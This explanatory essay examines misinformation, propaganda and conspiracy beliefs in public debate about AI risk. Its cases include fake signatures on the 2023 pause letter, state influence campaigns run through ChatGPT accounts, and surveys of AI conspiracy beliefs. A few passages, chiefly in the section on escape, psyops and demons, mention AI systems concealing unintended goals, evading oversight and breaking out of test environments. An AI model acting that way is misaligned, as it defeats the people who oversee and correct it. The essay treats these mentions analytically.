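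Propaganda is harder to define. Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell's textbook *Propaganda and Persuasion* defines it roughly as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape what people think and do for the propagandist's own ends. Propaganda can be accurate, and its makers can openly put their names to it. Max Tegmark's open campaign to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" and an advertising campaign against state AI laws both arguably fit the definition, but that doesn't show that anyone in either campaign lied.

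The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter cares only whether a statement has the right effect. Someone who posts whatever AI story gets the most clicks, alarming one day and glowing the next, may be bullshitting in this sense.

### Four tests

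These words overlap, and people often use them as insults. It is easier to ask four separate questions about a message:

1. Is the content false or misleading?
2. Does the speaker know that it is?
3. Does someone hide who is behind it or who paid for it?
4. Does someone manufacture agreement, so that a few people look like many?

| Case | Misleading content? | Speaker knows? | Hidden source or money? | Manufactured agreement? |
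|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity sincerely signs a statement | Only if the statement is | No | No | No |
| A creator exaggerates AI's water use | Yes | Perhaps, or doesn't care | Usually not | No |
| A labelled sponsored video | Depends on the script | Depends on the creator | Not the sponsor, but perhaps its donors | Possibly, if one sponsor pays many creators |
| A sincere speaker conceals professional help | Not about AI | Only about the help | Yes | Not necessarily |
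| Someone fakes a celebrity's endorsement | Yes | The faker does | Yes | Yes |
| A state-run network poses as local people | Sometimes | Yes, at least about who is posting | Yes | Yes |

Someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should care most about the content of a claim. Hidden sources and faked agreement matter more to people who believe a claim because of who makes it or because many others seem to believe it.

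Stephen Fry's signature on the 2025 superintelligence statement passes all four tests, as far as anyone knows. If superintelligence turns out to be harmless, he will have made an honest mistake. So will Mark Cuban if swarms of AI agents prove more dangerous than the reaction to social media posts. If Jacob Coxon hid professional help with his publicity, he misled viewers about that publicity, but that would not make his account of Anthropic false.

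### Water bottles and mown fields

*Memes > Doom*, Free Systems' count of TikTok and YouTube videos, gives examples of environmental claims that creators have greatly exaggerated. One TikTok video warns that the water bottle on the viewer's desk is "not going to exist in a couple of years" because AI is draining fresh water. Another tells people to delete ChatGPT because polar bears and penguins are dying. Residents near planned data centres have reasonable worries about their water supply, but those worries don't support either claim.

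The creators may well believe what they say, and viewers usually cannot tell whether they do. Caroline Jack, quoted in the Commons Social Change Library's *Disinformation vs Misinformation*, notes that intent is often hard to prove, so people tend to say "misinformation" when they are unsure of it. She adds that deceptive speakers can exploit this caution to stay credible.

Carelessness is sometimes easier to show than deceit. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti Data Center Slop With AI* describes hundreds of Facebook pages, with names like "Life in Texas", that post AI-generated pictures opposing data centres. One page for fans of Alabama's football team said an Alabama mother and daughter had refused $26 million for their farm. The women did refuse the money, but they live in Kentucky, and the page also got the acreage wrong. Whoever runs the page seems to have wanted a story that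 Alabama fans would click on, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit.

Many of the pages share a picture of a field into which a farmer has supposedly mown a protest message, with the details changed for each state. "According to FB, every farmer in every state has done this," one commenter wrote. The pictures are fake, but many Americans do oppose data centres. Nobody has identified all the people behind the pages, but 404 Media thinks they aim to make money from advertisements and links.

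Satire can also mislead people. In October 2026, a quotation attributed to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, spread, saying that data centres should have priority over people for water. Lead Stories' *Jeff Bezos Did NOT Say Water Should Be Prioritized For Data Centers* (2026) found no record of the remark and traced it to an account that called itself satire but had a profile picture imitating the BBC's logo. Fallis doesn't count satire as disinformation, because satirists don't mean to mislead anyone. That is harder to believe of an account that copies a news organisation's logo.

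### Faked names on a real letter

The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development carried several fake signatures. Pirate Wires reported that Sam Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list of signatories before the press embargo lifted. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, confirmed that both signatures were fake. He said the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it learned of the problem. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing the *Guardian*, also lists China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun among the fake signatories. LeCun said publicly that he did not support the letter.

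These names could have misled readers more than an ordinary fake would. Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop training its next model, and LeCun seemed to have abandoned his well-known scepticism. Readers who give extra weight to people speaking against their own interests or reputations would have been misled the most.

The person who entered the names presumably knew they were false. The institute seems to have spread misinformation by mistake because it didn't check them. Fallis argues that an innocent error can become disinformation if the source sees that the error is misleading people and doesn't correct it when it has the chance. By that standard, the institute's quick removal of the names matters a good deal. Readers also can't infer anything about a person's real views from a faked signature, since Altman and Gates both signed the extinction statement two months later.

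Faked videos could be more convincing than faked signatures. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* found accounts using deepfakes of real doctors and academics to sell health products. One professor appeared to give advice on the menopause, which is not his field, in videos partly based on his appearance before a parliamentary committee. Someone could use the same method to make Geoffrey Hinton appear to announce a date for human extinction or withdraw all his warnings.

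### State-run campaigns about AI

People working for governments have already posted about AI while pretending to be someone else. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. Users in the first group posed as Americans from various backgrounds. They wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. They posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks these users worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

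Much of this material drew on real reporting, so a fact-checker looking only at the claims about electricity might have found little to correct. The deception was mainly about who was speaking, since posts that seemed to come from ten worried Americans may all have come from one office in China.

The second group produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI linked it to a set of X accounts whose supposed owners complained that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI says those complaints were entirely false. The company has an interest in denying them, but it also gives evidence that the accounts were fake: several were created in late 2025, had few or no followers, and quoted the same post within hours of each other.

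Neither campaign achieved much. Most of the posts got little or no visible response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such operations spread.

Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) covers a wider range of activity. The company, which sells intelligence about online threats, counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, about four a day. An article on a state broadcaster's own website may be propaganda, but it doesn't hide its source. A Russian operation called Storm-1516 hid its source by publishing an invented story about a data centre in Armenia on a fake version of the technology site TechCrunch. The story warned of a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days. A second story, on an imitation of Gizmodo, carried the name of a real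 journalist who had not written it.

In August 2026 X said it had found 200,000 accounts tied to suspected Chinese influence operations, of which about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that figure alongside a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points since February and March. Nothing in X's announcement suggests that the 200 accounts caused the rise. The headline goes further than the article, and many people will have seen only the headline.

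These campaigns mostly used worries that Americans already had about bills, water and privacy. As OpenAI, Alethea and X describe them, none made claims about human extinction.

### Why forecasts are hard to classify

A probabilistic forecast is hard to prove false. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. If humanity is doing well in 2036, that won't show he was wrong, because a 10% chance of catastrophe leaves a 90% chance of avoiding it.

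Suppose a reader thinks that forecasts of a 10% and a 1% chance of human extinction by 2036 are equally likely to be right. Survival has a probability of 90% under the first forecast and 99% under the second, so if humanity survives, the reader should still give the 10% forecast a 48% chance of being right (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99)). Survival would be strong evidence against a forecast of 99% but very weak evidence for a forecast of zero, since most of the people who were worried also thought survival was more likely than not.

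A single day's weather can't show whether a 10% chance of rain was accurate, but weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so anyone can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days they gave that chance. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way. A forecast without a date is even harder to test, because the speaker can always say the disaster is still to come.

People can still lie about a forecast by misstating their own estimate, whatever happens later. A campaigner who privately puts the risk of extinction at 1% and tells donors 20% is lying. So is an executive who privately puts it at 20% and tells reporters there is nothing to worry about. Coxon accused company leaders of something like this. Outsiders would probably need an internal message or a recording to prove either lie.

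Speakers can also misreport what experts think, which is easier to check. AI experts disagree sharply about extinction, so a video or post is misleading if it says that they all expect AI to kill everyone or that no serious expert is worried.

President Trump's description of these fears as a "hoax" claims more than that the risk is low, because a hoax requires someone who knows the story is false. Hubinger could sincerely believe in the danger even if it were tiny, so evidence that AI is safe would not show that the warnings were a hoax. On 28 September 2026 Pope Leo XIV told reporters that concerns about AI going rogue were not "fake news", according to the Associated Press' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). He wanted people to discuss and act on the safety problems that experts had raised. Someone who thinks a catastrophe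 is very unlikely could agree with him.

### A misleading feed made of honest posts

Suppose 100 AI researchers each post an honest estimate of the chance of extinction. Ninety say 5%, five say 99% and five say zero. The extreme posts start the most arguments, so a feed that rewards replies shows a user those ten and none of the others. The researchers' average estimate is about 9%, but the average in the user's feed is about 50%. The user may conclude that researchers are either sure of doom or dismiss it, even though every post was honest.

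The feed's selection has no speaker, so the question of what the speaker knows doesn't apply. The feed can give a user the wrong idea without anyone at the company wanting it to. On Fallis's account, it might still count as disinformation if the company systematically benefited from the false impression. But a platform earns money from attention, and it would earn just as much from an accurate picture that held the user's attention for as long.

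*Knowledge and Disinformation* counts content as disinformation if it tends to generate ignorance under normal conditions, even if the content is true and nobody means to deceive. This definition covers the feed more easily and draws attention to harm that fact-checkers miss. But it also seems to cover the *Tribune*'s headline, and people have good reasons to treat an editor who made a mistake differently from one who lied.

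A company's lack of intent stops being an excuse if its engineers measure the distortion, know how to reduce it and leave it alone. Fallis's point about failing to correct an error would then apply to them. The software still wouldn't be capable of deceit, but the people running it would know that it was misleading users.

### When the accusation is the tactic

In spring 2026, hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, claimed that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government and called his evidence "irrefutable". He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit. Richards (2026) argues in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that such accusations are becoming more common because dissent is easier to dismiss once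 it has been linked to a foreign power.

Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported similar accusations from AI industry groups. Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, contrasts Alethea's findings with a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of respondents, and 63% of Republicans, opposed a local AI data centre, while 53% of respondents opposed a nuclear power plant.

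Richards accepts that the posts Alethea found are real, and he finds some of the fake accounts concerning, but he objects that Alethea groups fabricated stories with accurate ones. He says nearly all its examples of foreign influence are translations, reposts or rewrites of work by American journalists and researchers, such as thermal images that PBS had broadcast. Alethea told him that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", yet it also warned that the activity could lead to stalled permits and radicalised opposition. The company even includes an American political candidate's video attacking data centres because the Lego-like animation resembled Iranian propaganda, although the candidate posted it under their own name and did not hide who was behind it.

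The distinction behind the word "disinformation" is useful even though people can abuse the word. The four tests let us judge an accusation and its target by the same rules. The Chinese accounts that posed as Americans hid their source and faked agreement, even when their claims about electricity prices came from good newspapers. O'Leary spoke under his own name, but he presented a serious accusation as certain when, by his own later account, he had no evidence for it. A similar post by a stranger in China doesn't make the protesters in Utah less sincere, and Reuters' reporting on electricity costs doesn't become false when a Chinese state outlet repeats it.

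Even fair tests can give a lopsided picture if people apply them to only one side. OpenAI can most easily find operations that use ChatGPT. Elon Musk, who owns X, also owns AI businesses that depend on data centres. Neither company has much reason to search hard for hidden accounts that praise data centres, and X didn't say in its announcement, as Walker reports it, whether any of the other 199,800 accounts praised them. The influencers who probably took money to defend chip sales to China also mostly hid it from their followers, and a watchdog that criticises AI companies found them.

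## When is a belief about AI risk a conspiracy belief?

A conspiracy belief, in the literal sense, is the belief that a small group is secretly acting together to bring about or hide something important. Model Republic reports that more than 80 influencers took undisclosed money to share articles about AI. If that is right, a small group secretly worked together to shape public opinion. Anyone who accepts the evidence for this holds a conspiracy belief, and the belief is probably true. But people who call a view of AI risk a "conspiracy theory" usually mean that it is foolish. It helps to ask first whether the view involves a secret plot, and then whether there is good reason to believe in the plot.

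### What is wrong with conspiracy theories?

In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event that gives an important role to a fairly small group acting in secret. He wanted to show that nobody should believe a bad conspiracy theory, whatever its details, as the philosopher David Hume had tried to show for miracles. In *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*, Hagen (2022) recounts how this attempt failed. Bad theories tend to contradict an official story, assume wicked motives and seize on details that the story leaves unexplained, but the correct suspicions about President Nixon and Watergate did the same.

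Keeley also rejects the common complaint that nobody can prove a conspiracy theory false. Nixon really did mislead investigators, so the people who suspected him were right to distrust some of the evidence in his favour. Keeley's objection is to distrust that keeps spreading. After the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, some people suspected that federal firearms agents had known about it beforehand. The FBI investigated and reported no such thing, so to keep their theory these people had to believe that the FBI was in on it, and then that the reporters who must have come across the truth were too. A believer who goes on like this ends up trusting nobody who could correct them. Keeley also doubts that so many people could keep a secret. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Karl Popper had argued decades earlier that conspiracies happen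 but few succeed, because events seldom turn out as anyone intended.

Keeley's objection doesn't apply to every conspiracy theory. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) points out that only theories about plots with pervasive influence require such widespread distrust. Someone who thinks one marketing firm hid its payments can still trust newspapers, courts and universities.

The British philosopher Quassim Cassam is more hostile to conspiracy theories. In his book *Conspiracy Theories* (2019), he capitalises the term when he means theories such as the claim that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. He sees these theories primarily as political propaganda. He also argues that they are unlikely to be true because they are speculative, contrarian and amateurish, and that critics should examine their political purpose as well as their evidence.

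M R. X. Dentith, another philosopher, objects to judging conspiracy theories as a class. For Dentith, any explanation that cites a conspiracy as an important cause is a conspiracy theory, and the only way to find out whether it is true is to examine the evidence. Dentith and Keeley write in *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories* that such theories are probably as old as secret plotting. An example in Keeley's 1999 article supports Dentith's view. Keeley listed several conspiracy theories to test his readers' "conspiracy literacy", including one that the US National Security Agency monitored and recorded all transatlantic communications. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the agency and its British partner were collecting a huge amount of this traffic, though not all of it.

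Cassam could accept the story about the influencers and deny that it is a Conspiracy Theory in his sense, because it rests on tracking links that anyone can inspect. Dentith would presumably call it a conspiracy theory with good evidence. Both would believe the story, but they would disagree about whether calling something a conspiracy theory is ever a reason to doubt it.

Psychologists mostly study why some people believe many conspiracy theories at once. They measure a general tendency to suspect plots, often called conspiracy mentality. In one questionnaire, for instance, they ask whether somebody is hiding evidence of contact with aliens. A high score may help explain why a person believes a theory, but it can't show that the theory is false.

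### Escape, psyops and demons

Some beliefs about AI sound alike but need quite different evidence.

| Belief | Names a secret plot? | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may escape human control | No | Capable systems evade oversight in realistic tests | More capable systems stay under control even when testers try hard to make them fail |
| AI companies benefit when their product sounds powerful | No | Investors or customers pay more after hearing warnings | Warnings drive customers away or bring costly regulation |
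| AI companies invented extinction risk to sell AI | Yes | Internal plans to spread a story that executives privately dismiss | Earlier warnings from people with nothing to sell |
| Warnings are a funded psyop | Yes | Secret payments for scripts that the speakers don't believe | Speakers who held the view before anyone paid them |
| AI is demonic | Only in some versions | Effects that neither software nor human choices can explain | Ordinary causes, such as the text a model learned from |

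The first belief is about a technology, and the event it describes hasn't happened, so it doesn't fit Keeley's definition. Some versions do involve secrecy. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) summarises one, in which an AI acquires a goal its designers did not intend and conceals it until it can act. Seymour replies that a language model no more has goals of its own than a thermostat does. This dispute is about how AI works, and neither side has to accuse anybody of lying. The incidents of summer 2026, in which models broke out of their test environments, are some evidence for the belief, though they fell far short of a permanent loss of control.

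A warning can become a conspiracy belief if someone adds that people are hiding the danger. Jacob Coxon came close to this when he wrote that AI executives hide their fear from the press.

"Psyop" is short for psychological operation, a military term for a campaign to influence what people think and do. People who call AI warnings a psyop disagree about who is responsible. In 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, complained of a "doomer industrial complex". He was criticizing effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and has funded a lot of AI safety work. Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, instead blames the "Chatbot Industrial Complex", meaning AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

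Both men can point to real funding, but openly paying people who already believe something is neither secret nor deceptive. The best evidence so far for a hidden campaign of warnings is the script that Sabine Hossenfelder says a lobbying firm offered her for an undisclosed client. Adelstein, a defender of effective altruism, laughed off the related charge that the movement is a cult, telling Fortune (2025) that it would be one dedicated to "saving 50,000 lives a year". That is a decent answer about the movement's character, but it leaves open who paid for which message about AI.

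The broad version of the psyop theory has the problem that Keeley describes, in that believers must keep adding people to the plot. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, said that Coxon was right. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, then called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC, and Pope Leo XIV said that the concerns were not "fake news". A believer would have to count all three as part of the operation. The narrower suspicion that a public relations firm booked Coxon's interviews doesn't require any of them to be involved, and a few emails or invoices could settle it.

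Some TikTok videos claim that AI is demonic, which can mean several things. A speaker who means that chatbots do evil things to vulnerable people is making a moral judgement, and cases of harm are evidence for it. Someone who thinks that engineers are knowingly summoning demons believes in a secret plot. Others mean that a spirit is literally at work in the machine, with no human plotters. A chatbot that talks like a devil is poor evidence of a spirit, because it learned from human writing, which includes many depictions of devils.

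Thelot finds religious ideas about the end of the world in more secular talk of an AI apocalypse too, and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That conclusion doesn't follow from the resemblance. A nuclear war would also resemble the end of the world in many religious texts, and governments still have good reason to prevent one.

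### Do extinction warnings sell AI?

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, applies a similar idea to extinction warnings. AI is extremely expensive to build, and it isn't yet clear how the companies will earn the money back. Serazio argues that to justify some of the highest valuations in history, they need to seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history. Saying that AI could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful, and implies that it can also handle routine tasks such as work emails.

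Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, answers that the risks can be real and the warnings can still be part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He notes that the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, so alarm at least didn't deter investors.

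Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has gained control of the terms of the debate. He says technology companies drew on old stories about intelligent machines and encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC programme *Newsnight*, the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball suspects the companies have told this story so successfully that they now believe it. If so, the industry could benefit from the myth without anyone lying.

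Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He adds that the danger gives the companies a reason to continue, because they can argue that someone less careful would otherwise build the same thing.

Others make a claim about intent. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says the companies' motive is money. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for Pull The Plug, a British campaign critical of AI, Jones (2026) accuses the industry of using disinformation to promote itself. Evidence that the companies profit from fear doesn't establish either claim, because a business can profit from fear of a real danger, as locksmiths do from fear of burglary.

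It isn't obvious that AI companies profit from warnings about AI's dangers, though. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares them to a firm selling a microwave that cooks food perfectly but paralyses the family and might kill them. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, and the television commercials he studied advertise help with book clubs and children's fan letters. If the warnings do help sell AI, they probably work better on investors than on households. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, argues that "scaring off customers isn't a concern" for a company whose product is fearsome power. That seems more plausible when the customer is an employer afraid of falling behind its rivals than when it is a parent choosing a homework app. Researchers could test whether the warnings attract investors by showing similar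 investors the same pitch with and without a warning about extinction.

Not all AI companies have used this pitch. In 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, dismissed the "fantastical stories" about doom as distractions, according to Mollman (2023). Gizmodo observes that executives who used to warn the public are now telling people to calm down. This change could count against the commercial argument, since companies would have little reason to abandon a successful pitch. But executives may have dropped it because it became too dangerous once people started attacking their homes.

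The claim that companies invented extinction risk is much weaker, because the warnings are older than the companies. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told radio listeners to expect "the machines to take control" at some stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded a nonprofit in 2000 that soon devoted itself to preventing an AI disaster, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI began. The warnings also influenced the companies. According to Seymour, fear of what AI might do was part of the justification for founding OpenAI, and Sam Altman has written that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI".

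AI companies could still have amplified a warning that others gave first. People outside the companies aren't always independent either, since many have read Bostrom, and some have books to sell or grants to win. But Turing had no AI company to promote, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the dangers.

Even if AI companies warn about danger for commercial reasons, that only makes their warnings weaker evidence of danger. It isn't a reason to think AI is safe, or to ignore people who have nothing to gain.

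### A conspiracy theory without conspirators

Heaven (2025), in the MIT Technology Review essay *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, compares believers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) to conspiracy theorists. AGI usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. The comparison covers both people who expect AGI to save the world and people who expect it to kill everyone. He thinks both groups believe they have seen a truth that outsiders miss, hope for salvation, and move their dates when a prediction fails. For example, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many of them in 2025, they expected AGI a little later.

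Heaven admits that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy, and that its believers don't accuse any secret group of holding it back. By Keeley's definition, then, belief in AGI is not a conspiracy theory, because a conspiracy theory needs conspirators. Towards the end, Heaven suggests that Silicon Valley's leaders might be the "shadowy puppet masters", since the idea serves their interests. But they have promoted AGI loudly and in public, while conspirators act in secret.

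Changing the date after every failed prediction is a fault, but people can also underestimate how fast AI will improve. Both experts and superforecasters did so in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. A sceptic who dismisses each advance as not real intelligence may be just as hard to refute as a believer whose deadline is always two years away.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Heaven that it was "completely backwards" to call AGI an article of faith. He said the sceptics were denying the obvious, though he conceded that nobody knows for sure. On a web forum, one reader of the MIT Technology Review essay granted that some believers act like a cult but objected that this has no bearing on whether people can build a mind. Mind Matters, a website sceptical of claims about machine intelligence, quoted the essay approvingly.

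Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) republished part of Heaven's piece under a headline that called this fear "just another conspiracy theory". The headline leaves out Heaven's "not exactly" and the hopes for AGI that he mocked along with the fears.

### Are people who fear AI conspiracy-minded?

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, surveyed 298 people in the United States and found that those with a stronger conspiracy mentality had more negative attitudes to AI. Ali (2025) suggests one reason might be that such people expect an evil force to use AI against humanity. But the survey measured attitudes to AI in general and did not test whether fear of extinction from AI is linked to belief in plots. The result also does not mean that most people who dislike AI are conspiracy-minded, since they could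 have ordinary reasons, such as a job that AI might replace.

Researchers have also built questionnaires to measure conspiracy beliefs about AI itself. Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, tested one on 788 adults in Turkey recruited through social media and internet forums. Scores correlated at 0.51 with belief in conspiracy theories in general, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So general conspiracy belief could account for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

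The questionnaire probably doesn't measure only conspiracy beliefs. One statement in the original pool was that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and become "capable of ruling humans". Hinton would probably agree with much of that, and it doesn't mention a plot. Scores were more closely related to worry about AI replacing jobs (0.65) than to general conspiracy belief. The respondents were mostly young, and their average score was about 3.7 out of 5. Those with postgraduate education scored higher than those who had only finished high school. Either most of the respondents believe in AI conspiracies, especially the best educated, or the questionnaire partly measures ordinary concern about AI.

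*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 1,897 people in total. In half of the ten statements participants rated, the plotters were human, such as governments and corporations using AI to monitor people constantly. In the other half, the plotter was AI itself, which for example "intentionally collects human information" to control humanity. In the first study, people who agreed with one kind of statement usually agreed with the other (a correlation of 0.78), so the researchers combined them into one score. This makes sense for measuring suspicion, but it mixes beliefs about what AI might do with beliefs about what governments are secretly doing.

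In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, participants read about an AI system for shopping or banking, and the researchers varied how independently it worked and how well its interests matched those of its users. People agreed more with the conspiracy statements when the system was more independent or less aligned with its users, apparently because they then saw AI as a greater threat to society. Warnings about extinction also describe independent, misaligned AI, so they might encourage conspiracy beliefs even when the people giving them accuse nobody of plotting. The researchers did not test such warnings.

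Both questionnaires focus on plots to use AI against people, so someone convinced that donors or AI companies invented the whole danger might score low on either.

### How often feeds show distrust of institutions

In *Anti-Establishment Sentiment on TikTok*, Xu, Hasell and Tomkins (2025) looked for videos claiming that institutions such as the government, banks or scientists work against ordinary people. Anti-establishment sentiment is broader than conspiracy belief, since someone can think that banks cheat their customers openly. In autumn 2024, the researchers set up 48 automated accounts that each followed six lifestyle accounts and six news channels. The automated accounts browsed TikTok's For You page twice a day for about five weeks and watched roughly half the videos it offered.

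Of the 37,012 videos the researchers collected, only 0.48% expressed anti-establishment sentiment, or about four videos per account over the whole period. They also used keywords to collect 26,783 videos from 2022 and 2023, and found that this sentiment was far more common in some subjects than in others.

| Videos found by keyword | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 45.1% | 20% |
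| Finance | 4.3% | 4% |
| Wellness | 1.3% | Less than 1% |

The 45% figure may be too high. In a check of 103 videos, the paid volunteers whose labels trained the software found anti-establishment sentiment in about 60% more videos than an expert did. Searching for words like "illuminati" and "flatearth" was also bound to find many videos with that sentiment. Still, the difference between subjects is far too large for these errors to explain.

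Anti-establishment videos about conspiracies got fewer likes, comments and shares than other videos about conspiracies. Anti-establishment videos about finance got slightly more comments and shares than other finance videos, but fewer likes. So expressing distrust of institutions doesn't always get creators more engagement.

The University of Michigan's *Conspiracy content drives anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok, YouTube* (2025) says that people who seek out conspiracy content will find it regularly. That is a reasonable guess from the keyword searches, but none of the 48 accounts behaved like a person looking for conspiracies. So the study can't show how much TikTok would have changed the feed of someone who watched one video about a secret plot to the end and then looked for another.
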